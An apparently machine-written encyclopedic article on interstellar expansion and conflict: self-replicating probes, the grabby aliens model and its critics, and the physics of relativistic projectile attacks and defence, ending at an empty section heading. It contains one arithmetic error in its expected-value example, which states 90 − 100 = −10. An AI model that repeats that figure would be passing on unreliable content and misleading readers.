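# Conflict, bargaining and cooperation between interstellar civilizations

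## Background: how civilizations could spread, and what a meeting would be

Researchers who study relations between interstellar civilizations try to work out what would happen if two societies that had each spread beyond their home star met. They draw on astronomy, physics, game theory, history and moral philosophy. Nobody knows whether any civilization other than humanity's exists, but physics limits how fast any civilization could travel, signal or attack, whatever its biology or customs. In this literature, "civilization" covers any society with advanced technology, including a society of artificial minds. An expanding civilization, which the economist Robin Hanson calls "grabby", keeps settling new star systems or galaxies and visibly uses their resources.

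### Settlement at a fraction of light speed

Voyager 1, the most distant human-made object, left Earth in 1977. NASA calculates that it reaches a distance of one light-day, about 26 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026. At that average speed, a trip to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun at 4.2 light-years, would take about 75,000 years. Most proposals for settling the galaxy therefore assume much higher speeds, and use small machines instead of large crewed ships.

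A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, lands on an asteroid or planet in a new star system, mines it, builds copies of itself and sends them on to other stars. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) traces the proposal back at least to papers that Robert Freitas and Frank Tipler published in 1980. If each probe makes two copies, 38 rounds of copying yield more probes than the Milky Way has stars (about 250 billion), so the pace depends mostly on travel time. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe moving at a tenth of light speed crosses the galaxy, which is some 100,000 light-years wide, in a million years. Estimates for exploring the whole disk run from ten million years, cited in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019),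 to a billion years, the upper end of William Newman and Carl Sagan's 1981 range. Even the longest of these is less than a tenth of the galaxy's age of about 13 billion years.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) extended the argument to other galaxies. They used exploratory engineering, which takes techniques that known physics permits and considers whether a civilization could plausibly master them. They relied mainly on two assumptions. The first is that humans can eventually do on purpose whatever happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence. The second is that humans can automate any task they can perform, so scale alone is no obstacle.

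Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms, based on examples such as the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns. As a cautious upper bound they take 500 tonnes, from a detailed design by Freitas. Machinery at home, such as a magnetic coilgun, can launch the probe. Stopping is harder because the probe must carry its own rocket, and the rocket's mass rises very steeply with speed. To bring 30 grams to rest, a fission rocket needs a starting mass of about 31 tonnes at half the speed of light and about 32 million tonnes at 80% of light speed.

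Automated machinery takes Mercury apart and turns the material into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors that orbits the Sun and gathers its energy. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each batch of collectors powers the mining of material for a larger one. Although a batch takes five years to process and place, the planet is gone after about 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The swarm then powers the launch of several probes towards every galaxy they could ever reach. The number of reachable galaxies is finite because the universe is expanding, and the more distant galaxies recede too fast for a probe to catch.

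| Rocket used for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Swarm output needed, 30 g replicators | Swarm output needed, 500 t replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg claim only that such a project is possible, and they identify its weakest points as the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. A grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits a probe travelling at 99% of light speed with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed to get one through rises exponentially with the density of such grains. For the farthest galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate 31 probes per galaxy, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the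 same formula gives about 700 trillion probes per galaxy.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, doubts that probes can keep copying themselves reliably. Any replicator with parts of finite accuracy passes on small faults, and Kowald argues that, given finite resources and lifespans, the best probe design always ends in an error catastrophe, a runaway build-up of faults that halts the probes not far from home. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) contains two replies: a probe that keeps its hereditary information intact does not accumulate errors, and a population of probes keeps spreading as long as it replicates faster than it fails. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme is also less vulnerable to this problem than most, since it reaches nearly every star in two or three generations of replicators, though the industry in each system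 would still have to copy its own machines many times. The dispute is about reliability over very long periods, and neither side points to a law of physics that forbids settlement.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization stays at home only if every group within it prefers to, or if the others can restrain those that want to leave. Some groups might want to spread what they value, and others to escape a dominant power, which might send "police probes" ahead to stop them. A civilization with no use for distant galaxies might still take them to keep them from a rival. This last motive matters for conflict because one side's precaution looks like aggression to the other.

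### The Kardashev scale

Astronomers rank hypothetical civilizations by the power they use, on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published in 1964. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, gives the original values. Type I meant roughly the Earth of 1964, at 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilization uses the full output of its star (4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun), and a Type III civilization that of its galaxy (4 × 10³⁷ watts). Later writers often take Type I to mean all the power that a planet receives from its star. Gurses uses a continuous version,

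K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts, so that each whole step stands for ten billion times more power. Humanity used on average 1.9 × 10¹³ watts in 2025, which gives K = 0.73. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would bring its builders close to Type II.

The Kardashev scale is a measure of energy use, but it predicts growth poorly. Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year and calculated that humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) compares that projection with six decades of data on world energy production and finds a substantial mismatch. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) cautions that the scale ties growth in energy use to growth in territory, although a civilization could have one without the other. A civilization that never leaves its own star may never meet another, however much power it uses.

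### Light lag

Nothing travels faster than light, so seeing, signalling and aiming across space all involve a delay, called light lag. When Voyager 1 is one light-day from Earth, an engineer who sends it a command waits two days for the reply.

A question sent from Earth to a settlement at Proxima Centauri, a neighbouring star, could bring an answer after 8.4 years, so two governments at that distance could negotiate slowly within one diplomat's career. An exchange across the full width of the Milky Way would take 200,000 years, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. An exchange with the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would take five million years.

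The light delay affects aiming twice. Rob Wiblin, presenting an analysis of war between galaxies by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, points out that a gunner in Andromeda would see a target in the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and that the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Fast ships also give little warning relative to the length of their journey. A ship that crosses the galaxy at 80% of light speed takes 125,000 years, and the light from its departure arrives only 25,000 years before it does.

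The delay also limits how far a government can rule. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) applies a historical analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires to space, and concludes that one government could hold territory out to about six light-months from its centre. Proxima Centauri is more than eight times as far away. If Gottlieb is right, even the first interstellar settlement would in time govern itself.

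### Who could meet

Civilizations that arose independently on different worlds would know nothing of each other before they met, and would probably be of very different ages. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that three quarters of the stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun, so another civilization could well have a head start of many millions of years on ours.

The other possibility is a meeting between branches of one civilization that have drifted apart. A speaker in an interview published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours expects humanity's descendants to become too dispersed to coordinate. Those descendants might be biological or AI systems. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, an AI runs the replicator, so machines would arrive everywhere first. Copying errors could also make machines diverge from their makers. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial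 Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes how small errors would only create variants, while a larger one might produce probes that no longer recognize the parent line as their own and consume it as raw material.

How far branches of a civilization drift apart depends on how they travel. Hanson pictures settlement by short hops, in which each colony founds the next and, over many generations, selection favours colonists who expand fast and leave nothing behind. Armstrong and Sandberg object that probes can go straight to distant targets, so as few as two steps may separate the parent culture from its farthest colony, leaving far less room for such evolution. Even a much-changed branch would meet its relatives already knowing something of their language, history and technology, which strangers would not.

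### What could happen when they meet

Four broad outcomes cover most of the cases that writers discuss.

- Avoidance: the parties keep apart. They may simply have no interest in each other, or they may be hiding. On the dark forest hypothesis civilizations stay silent because others destroy, out of caution, any civilization they notice.
- Division: the parties split territory or resources, by agreement or by habit, and may trade. Wiblin expects a patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first usually keeps it.
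- Coercion: one party obtains what it wants by threats or domination and leaves the other in existence. Gottlieb imagines aliens who enslave humanity and condemn it to hard labour in near-constant pain.
- War: at least one party uses force to destroy the other or to seize what it holds.

The distinctions between them are blurry. If two neighbours respect a frontier only because each fears the other's weapons, the outcome is still division, but if one pays tribute out of the same fear, it is coercion. A relationship could also pass through several of these outcomes, and because of light lag, one side might believe itself at peace for thousands of years after the other had attacked.

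### Why it matters who uses distant resources

Moral philosophers compare such futures by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth −1,000. Its expected value is 90 − 100 = −10, so it is a bad bet even though it will probably turn out well. Expected value also gives great weight to large but unlikely futures. Gottlieb repeats a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that if humanity has a 1% chance of lasting another billion years on Earth, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 10¹⁵.

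Longtermists hold that people today should be particularly concerned with how the far future unfolds. Since other stars could support vastly more lives than Earth can, Gottlieb reasons that most of the expected value or disvalue of the future lies in scenarios that include space settlement. People who hold a strict person-affecting view dispute the premise, because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that people who never come into existence have lost nothing.

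The sum can also be negative. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than has existed so far. Gottlieb points out that a larger population will contain more suffering in total even if nearly everyone lives well, so the term should cover only futures in which lives are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. How much weight to give such a future depends on an ethical judgement about how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering, and some philosophers think no amount does.

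If humanity's descendants left a galaxy alone, another civilization might settle it later. The value of humanity's own expansion therefore depends partly on whether that civilization would be kinder or crueller than humanity.

### What evidence there is

There is no direct evidence of how civilizations spread between stars or what happens when they meet. Astronomers have found no confirmed sign of a Type II civilization, according to *Kardashev's Conundrum*, let alone of two civilizations in contact. In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Hart and Tipler argued that the absence of visitors shows humanity is alone. Vidal and colleagues call this argument flawed because scientists have barely begun to search systematically for probes or traces of past visits.

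The remaining evidence is indirect. Cosmological models can be used to estimate how far apart expanding civilizations would arise and when their territories would touch, given assumptions about how often intelligent life appears. Physics can be used to calculate what resources an attack would require and whether the target could see it coming or survive it. Game theory can identify the conditions under which two sides that both prefer peace would strike anyway. Bargaining theory can show when both sides would prefer some peaceful split to a fight, and when threats benefit the side making them. Researchers can use experiments and simulations to check whether people or programs behave as the theory predicts, though only for small stakes. Astronomical observations can rule out some large-scale activity if it would be bright enough to see from Earth.

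The only real cases of strangers with unequal technology meeting come from human history, and all of them involve a single species. The dispute over METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, or deliberately sending signals for others to find) shows how experts weigh the danger of contact when there is a real decision to make. International relations theory studies states that have no government above them, so it can suggest how branches of humanity might treat one another if they were too far apart to share a government.

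## Cosmological models: when and where expanding civilizations would meet

Expanding civilizations are easier to study from a distance than quiet ones. Quiet civilizations stay at home and leave few traces, so estimates of how many exist are largely guesswork. A civilization that filled galaxies and changed how they look would be hard to miss, so the fact that astronomers see none is evidence about how common such civilizations are and how fast they travel. The best-known use of that evidence is the grabby aliens model, published by Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*.

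### Hard steps and humanity's early date

The model builds on an idea the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Carter supposed that life must pass through several improbable stages, or "hard steps", before it produces a technological species, and that each step would on average take far longer than a planet stays habitable, so nearly all planets would fail to complete them. The chance that a planet has completed every step by time T is proportional to Tⁿ, where n is the number of hard steps. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a cell must collect several unlikely mutations (typically six or seven in humans) before it turns cancerous.

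Hanson and colleagues estimate n, the number of hard steps, from Earth's history. On a planet that completes all the steps, each one should on average take as long as the habitable time left at the end. Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after it opened, and about 1.1 billion years remain for complex life. An average of 1.1 billion years per step implies about 4 hard steps, and an average of 0.4 billion years implies 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

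These values make humanity look strangely early. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. If planets around those stars can host advanced life, the power law means most civilizations will arise there, in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even with six steps and a 10-billion-year limit on habitability, humanity is among about the earliest 11%.

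Their explanation is that if expanding civilizations fill the universe within the next several billion years, no civilization can arise in unoccupied space after that. Any civilization that sees an empty sky, as humanity does, must then be an early one.

### Three numbers and where they come from

In the model, expanding civilizations start at random places and spread in every direction at the same constant speed. They visibly change the regions they hold, prevent newcomers from arising there, and last until another expanding civilization displaces them. The pattern depends on the rate at which they appear, their speed, and the power n.

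Hanson and colleagues use today's date to estimate how often expanding civilizations appear. They assume that humanity has some chance of founding one within about ten million years, and that our position in cosmic history is typical of civilizations that do. They can then treat the universe's present age, 13.8 billion years, as a random draw from the starting dates of all expanding civilizations. They argue that this date is informative even if humanity never expands, just as a traveller on a strange planet can work out how high she could jump, and from that the strength of gravity, without jumping.

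The estimate of how fast civilizations expand is based on the fact that we see none in the sky. In the simulations, expanding civilizations hold on average a third to a half of the universe at the dates when new ones start. If their frontiers moved much slower than light, many civilizations would see occupied regions that look much larger in the sky than the full Moon. If the frontiers move nearly as fast as light, almost every place from which they could be seen has already been overrun. Hanson and colleagues find speeds below a third of light speed very unlikely and conclude that the speed is above half. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) described the same effect earlier, showing that no civilization may be visible beyond the Milky Way even when others already occupy much of the universe.

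To run the model, a computer scatters up to 100 million candidate starting points through space and time, then deletes any that fall in territory an earlier civilization has already reached. Hanson and colleagues report these results:

- Expanding civilizations control 40–50% of the universe's volume now.
- Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.
- Humanity's descendants, if they expand, could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

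The predicted meeting time varies widely even when the inputs are fixed. With six steps and expansion at half light speed, the meeting comes between 490 million and 2.2 billion years from now in the middle half of outcomes, and in less than 19 million years in one outcome in a hundred. At the paper's density of galaxies, the territories would be roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years across. Vidal and colleagues report that Olson's earlier models, which replace the simple power law with a more detailed account of when life could appear, give distances of around a billion light-years.

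If expanding civilizations grow out of quiet ones, quiet civilizations would be scarce too. With n at 6, we should expect another quiet civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if quiet civilizations outnumber expanding ones by more than 10,000 to one. The model includes no assumption about whether neighbours fight or keep the peace at their borders.

### Where the border falls

A civilization that starts expanding earlier can gain more territory before it meets another. Suppose civilizations A and B arise 1 billion light-years apart in non-expanding space. Both spread at half the speed of light, and A starts 200 million years before B. When B sets out, A has covered 100 million light-years, leaving a gap of 900 million light-years between A's frontier and B's home. The gap between their frontiers then shrinks by one light-year per year. They meet 900 million years after B's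 start and 1.1 billion years after A's, at 550 million light-years from A's origin and 450 million from B's.

B's settlers learn of A long before their home world does, because the light from A's start reaches B's advancing frontier about 370 million years before contact but reaches B's home only 100 million years before contact.

The border is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that bends around B. Each point on it lies 100 million light-years farther from A's origin than from B's, because A covered that distance before B left. If both kept spreading forever, A would end up with 55% of space and B with 45%.

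*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2016) works out the same geometry for the real universe. Olson assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first owns it, and that nobody shares or fights. He expects a thin border, because self-replicating probes would fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to travel between galaxies. To test whether smooth spheres approximate settlement by separate hops, he used a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies and allowed no hop longer than 60 million light-years. The shortest route to a galaxy averaged only 1.1% longer than the straight line.

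### What cosmic expansion changes

All distances below are comoving, which means that the expansion of the universe is divided out. The comoving distance between two galaxies stays nearly constant over time and equals the ordinary distance between them today.

The expansion of space makes little difference for civilizations a billion light-years apart. If A started expanding today, the frontiers in the example above would meet about 40 million years later than in static space, and the border would be in almost the same place.

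Over longer distances, the accelerating expansion of the universe can prevent a meeting. With Olson's figures, a probe that leaves today at almost the speed of light can never reach a galaxy more than 16.7 billion light-years away. At half light speed, its range halves to about 8.4 billion light-years, so two civilizations that both start today at that speed will never meet if they are more than 16.7 billion light-years apart. Slower civilizations can fail to meet even when they are close enough to see each other. For example, two civilizations 12 billion light-years apart and expanding at 30% of light speed would eventually see each other's light, but their frontiers would never touch.

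Tristan Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, estimates that humanity can still affect about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. That region is far wider than the spacing between expanding civilizations that Hanson and colleagues estimate, so on their figures nearly all of these civilizations would meet neighbours long before reaching the limit set by cosmic expansion.

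### What a young civilization loses when it sees another

Olson also considers a civilization like ours that is about to launch its first probes when it sees another just beginning to expand. If the other civilization is 3 billion light-years away and spreads at half the speed of light, its frontier will already have covered half the distance by the time light from the start of its expansion arrives.

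In Olson's model, both civilizations travel at the same speed because they would face the same practical limits. For a separation of 3 billion light-years, his formula gives the following volumes for the newcomer, measured in cubes a billion light-years on a side.

| Speed of both (share of light speed) | Newcomer's final volume if alone | Newcomer's final volume with the other | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
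| 30% | 530 | 290 | 55% |
| 50% | 2,440 | 860 | 35% |
| 75% | 8,230 | 1,350 | 16% |
| 90% | 14,220 | 910 | 6% |
| 99% | 18,930 | 120 | 0.6% |

Faster travel increases the newcomer's final volume up to about three quarters of light speed. Beyond that, more speed reduces it, because the other side's head start grows more than the newcomer's own reach. The other side's distance matters little. Over a wide range of speeds, the newcomer's final volume differs by less than a factor of two between facing a civilization just outside our supercluster and facing one 8 billion light-years away.

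A newcomer that sees two such civilizations is worse off, because they can surround it. If they lie 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, they surround it at expansion speeds above 76% of light speed. If they lie in opposite directions, about 29% is enough. Olson calls these best cases for the newcomer, since he assumes that it sees the others at the start of their expansion and that no unseen civilizations lie beyond them.

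Civilizations lose the most territory at the expansion speeds where they are least likely to see their neighbours coming. At 99% of light speed, the frontier arrives so soon after its light that few civilizations live in the interval between the two. If Hanson and colleagues are right about how fast civilizations expand, a young civilization would probably lose territory to neighbours it had not yet seen.

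### Disputes about the inputs

The most direct challenge has been to the hard steps. Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the idea that some hard steps occurred. Mills, Macalady and colleagues criticized it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in a journal in February 2025). They propose that Earth's surface was at first unfit for humans and for some of their ancestors, such as the first animals, and that each new kind of life appeared fairly quickly once conditions allowed it. On this view, humans arrived "on time", and the wait was long because the planet changed slowly. Smithsonian Magazine, in *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*, quotes Mills as saying that the transitions "may not have been hard or unlikely in the available time".

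If Mills and colleagues are right, the power law loses its basis, and so does the argument that only a deadline could explain why humanity appeared so early. Expanding civilizations could still exist, and might be more common if intelligence evolves easily, but the dates and distances would have to be derived differently.

Cook accepts hard steps but criticizes the statistical reasoning. He rebuilt the model with a range of starting estimates for each input, then updated them on humanity's date and the absence of visible neighbours. The answer depended on how one should learn from the fact that one exists, which is disputed in probability theory. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, which favours theories that make humanity typical. Under the self-indication assumption, they should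 reason as if picked from all possible observers, which favours theories with many civilizations in humanity's position.

Under the self-indication assumption, Cook finds a chance below 0.1% that humanity is alone in the observable universe. Under the self-sampling assumption, which he thinks Hanson and colleagues use implicitly, he finds a chance of 68% to 95%, depending on the starting estimates, so he rejects their conclusion.

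Cook traces the disagreement to a change of comparison group. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but then find humanity early by comparing it with civilizations on all planets. Cook argues that humanity is not particularly early among civilizations on planets like Earth, and that if the comparison includes all civilizations, humanity's place on a short-lived planet is itself evidence that hard steps are few or that long-lived stars are barren. After Hanson replied, Cook stood by this criticism but conceded that his own starting estimate for the number of steps was naive, because the difficulty of particular evolutionary transitions is a separate reason to expect many.

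Much depends on whether planets around red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that live longest, can support advanced life. If planets around long-lived stars certainly can, Cook finds expanding neighbours likely even under self-sampling. Astronomers may be able to settle that question, unlike the one about observers. For now, the possible outcomes vary widely. In one of Cook's scenarios, about 7,000 expanding civilizations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and the median wait before one becomes visible from Earth is 1.5 billion years. In another, about 150 arise and the median wait is 20 billion years.

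Work from 2026 has not closed the gap. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) argues that we are unlikely to be alone in the observable universe, because any estimate of how many civilizations exist has to allow for humanity. The paper acknowledges that statisticians and philosophers dispute whether humanity's existence can count as evidence in this way. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) defends its simple three-parameter model on the ground that every added assumption gives critics another point to attack. Hanson and colleagues make a similar defense of their own model, which they call oversimplified. It leaves out, for example, the clustering of galaxies and the possibility that parts of a civilization stop expanding or die.

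### Expansion without a visible trace

All the estimates of speed so far depend on occupied space looking different. Hanson and colleagues admit that the difference might be too subtle for astronomers to have noticed. In that case the empty sky would not rule out slow expansion, and they suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders.

In 2024, the philosopher Magnus Vinding proposed "quiet expansionist" civilizations, which spread widely without visibly altering their territory. They let new life arise there but prevent it from becoming a rival. Vinding suggests that a civilization that changes little might find it easier to hold together across many stars, or that it might want to study younger societies or hide from enemies. He presents the idea as a conjecture and does not claim that it is the most likely possibility.

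His positive argument uses the same reasoning about observers as Cook's. Grabby civilizations prevent societies like ours from arising in their territory and quiet ones do not, so a universe with more quiet expansion contains more observers in our position. Self-indication therefore favours quiet expansion over grabby expansion. Someone who rejects self-indication has much less reason to accept this, although self-sampling can also suggest that humanity lives inside quiet territory if the universe contains both quiet and grabby civilizations.

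One objection is that a single defiant faction could reveal the whole civilization by building on a visible scale. Vinding replies that a much larger quiet majority could chase the faction down, and that a civilization with a long head start could impose silence across a billion light-years. Another objection is that quiet civilizations might expand more slowly than grabby rivals and lose territory to them, because they could not capture most of a star's energy without changing how it looks from afar. Vinding doubts that the speeds differ much, because building huge structures also takes resources away from the frontier.

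Quiet expansion also has to explain why humanity appeared so early. Vinding answers that there may be no puzzle if only stars like the Sun support advanced life, and that quiet civilizations might set a deadline for new life by closing their territory to it once they meet a rival. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) takes the related view that the grabby model's parameters mainly constrain how densely expanding civilizations are scattered, and not so much whether anyone could see them. Under the grabby model, the nearest border is probably hundreds of millions of years away, but if expansion is quiet, humanity could already be inside another civilization's territory.

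## Physics of attack between neighbouring stars

Writers on interstellar war mostly discuss one weapon, the relativistic projectile or relativistic kill vehicle, which moves at a large fraction of light speed and destroys its target by kinetic energy alone. The best-known version is in Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski's novel *The Killing Star* (1995), where boulder-sized pieces of metal hit Earth at almost the speed of light and kill nearly everyone. The attackers strike because humans have learned to travel fast enough to do the same to others. Whether a real civilization would strike is a question for game theory, but physics limits how much damage a strike could do, how much warning the target would get, and what the target could do with that warning.

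### Energy

At everyday speeds, an object's kinetic energy is ½mv². Near the speed of light it rises much faster, and the exact formula is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

A projectile's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and γ is the Lorentz factor. At everyday speeds γ is almost exactly 1, and it grows without limit as the projectile's speed approaches c. For one tonne at half the speed of light, γ is 1.155, so the energy is 0.155 × 1,000 kg × 9 × 10¹⁶ m²/s², or about 1.39 × 10¹⁹ joules. This equals about 3.3 gigatons of TNT, at 4.18 × 10¹⁸ joules per gigaton.

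*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) gives the energy of a 1,000 kg object at several speeds. It puts the world's nuclear stockpile at 6.5 gigatons and the largest bomb ever exploded at 0.05 to 0.06 gigatons.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy of 1,000 kg (gigatons of TNT) | Multiple of the world's nuclear stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.107 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 0.709 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 3.33 | 0.5 |
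| 75% | 11 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 130.8 | 20 |

A projectile moving at a large fraction of light speed needs no warhead because its kinetic energy is destructive enough. According to *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), each kilogram carries about a megaton of kinetic energy at 30% of light speed, some 200 times the yield per kilogram of a large thermonuclear weapon. Korhonen concludes that any spacecraft able to reach another star in a reasonable time is a weapon of mass destruction, even if its builders mean no harm.

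The attacker has to supply all of this energy at launch. With a perfectly efficient launcher, accelerating one tonne to half of light speed would take eight or nine days of humanity's total energy use at the average 2025 rate, and reaching 99% of light speed would take about eleven months. A Type II civilization could supply the energy for the faster launch in less than two millionths of a second.

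In the online essay *Colder Wars*, the writer Gwern imagines attackers throwing comets, asteroids or even small moons. Halley's Comet has a mass of 2 to 3 × 10¹⁴ kg, and accelerating it to half the speed of light would take two to three hours of the Sun's entire output. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to the same speed would take more than 20,000 years of that output. A Type II civilization could therefore throw a comet but not a large moon.

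A projectile's energy alone does not determine how much damage it does. The air above each square metre of Earth weighs about ten tonnes, so a compact one-tonne projectile would hit a mass of air comparable to its own. It would probably release most of its energy in the atmosphere as radiation and a shock wave, devastating one region rather than the whole planet. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would need many such projectiles or heavier ones.

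### Warning time

Suppose an attacker at distance d launches a projectile at speed v. Light from the launch reaches the target after a time d/c, and the projectile arrives after d/v. The warning time is the difference:

W = d/v − d/c = d(1/v − 1/c).

A projectile launched from 10 light-years away at 90% of light speed takes 11.1 years to arrive. Light from the launch takes 10 years, so the target has at most 1.1 years of warning. At 99% of light speed, the flight takes 10.1 years and the warning is at most 37 days.

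These figures assume that the defenders see the launch. If they first notice the projectile later, the same formula applies, with d as the projectile's distance when the light they first see left it. For example, a projectile moving at 90% of light speed takes 4,000 seconds to cover one light-hour. If the defenders first see it at that distance, the light takes 3,600 seconds to reach them. By then the projectile has covered nine tenths of the distance, and they have 400 seconds before it arrives.

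| Speed (share of light speed) | Warning if seen at launch, 10 light-years away | Warning if first seen 1 light-hour away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 years | 9 hours |
| 50% | 10 years | 1 hour |
| 75% | 3.3 years | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 1.1 years | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 99% | 37 days | 36 seconds |

Defenders could place sensors far from home, where a projectile would pass close enough to spot, but the sensors' alarm cannot travel faster than light. An alarm from one light-year out would arrive 41 days before a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed, and less than four days before one at 99%.

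### Detection

Korhonen roughly estimated the impact energy and warning time of an attack by a craft like Project Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's 1970s design for an uncrewed probe to Barnard's Star. It would fly at 12% of light speed and hit with the energy of about 145 gigatons of TNT. He calculated that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect its heat at 10 to 20 times the Earth–Sun distance, which he counts as 12 to 24 hours of warning. That is roughly the craft's flight time from there, but its light also takes time to reach the telescope, so the warning would be closer to 10 to 20 hours. A projectile detected at the same distance but moving at 90% of light speed would give 9 to 18 minutes of warning.

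A purpose-built weapon would be harder to find than Daedalus. Korhonen expects its designers to reduce its heat signature, and he points out that an object flying straight at its target barely moves against the background stars. The weapon could also coast with its engine off.

A projectile fired at another star could not be perfectly dark, because interstellar gas would warm it. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) calculates this heating for the gram-sized probes that the Breakthrough Starshot project hopes to send to Alpha Centauri at a fifth of light speed. In gas with one atom per cubic centimetre, collisions would keep a probe's front surface at about 258 kelvin (−15 °C). The same formula gives roughly 130 to 180 kelvin in the thinner gas on the way to Alpha Centauri, and higher temperatures for faster objects.

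Relativity makes a fast ship brighter still as it approaches, because its radiation is concentrated in the direction of travel. *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) describes this as a headlight effect. *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (2012) proposes looking for starlight reflected by ships, and finds that the combined relativistic effects make a ship moving towards Earth more visible. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015), Yurtsever and Wilkinson write that an object very close to light speed would scatter the cosmic microwave background and might be detectable from great distances. Better detectors could spot a ship farther away, but the warning can never be longer than the time between the arrival of light from the launch and the arrival of the ship.

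### Interception and deflection

A defender only has to make a projectile miss. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis of asteroids as weapons, treats this as a defensive advantage, because the attacker needs the asteroid to follow one particular course and the defender can push it onto any other. Asteroids at their natural speeds are also slow enough for watchful defenders to see them coming.

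At relativistic speeds, the advantage depends on how early the defenders see the projectile. Suppose it approaches Earth at 90% of light speed, and they first see it by light that left it one light-hour away. If they fire a laser at once, the beam meets the projectile about 190 seconds later, when it is about 210 seconds from Earth. To make it miss, the laser must give it a sideways speed of about 30 kilometres a second, enough to shift it by Earth's radius in that time. If they saw it launch from 10 light-years away and fired immediately, 35 centimetres a second would be enough. But they would have to hit a small object half a light-year away, and one with its own motors could steer back.

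Blowing the projectile apart helps little unless the pieces have time to spread out. Gwern points out that if a bomb shatters a billion tonnes of ice headed for New York, the same mass of ice is still headed there. Fragments of a projectile shattered at the Moon's distance while moving at 90% of light speed would reach Earth in 1.4 seconds, and would need a sideways speed of about 4,500 kilometres a second to miss it.

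Gwern also considers whether lasers dug into an asteroid's surface could defend it. A planet can build bigger weapons, bury its people deep underground and use its oceans to absorb waste heat. But the asteroid only has to survive until impact, even if its lasers lose every exchange. Gwern says it is unclear which side has the advantage and assumes the worse case for defenders, so the essay's conclusion that attackers win rests partly on that assumption. Defenders would have time for such a contest against a slow comet, but not against a projectile that arrives minutes after they see it.

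Korhonen judges that humanity could not reliably detect or intercept such projectiles with present or near-future technology, and that doing so would require extensive equipment stationed away from Earth.

### Dust, gas and aim

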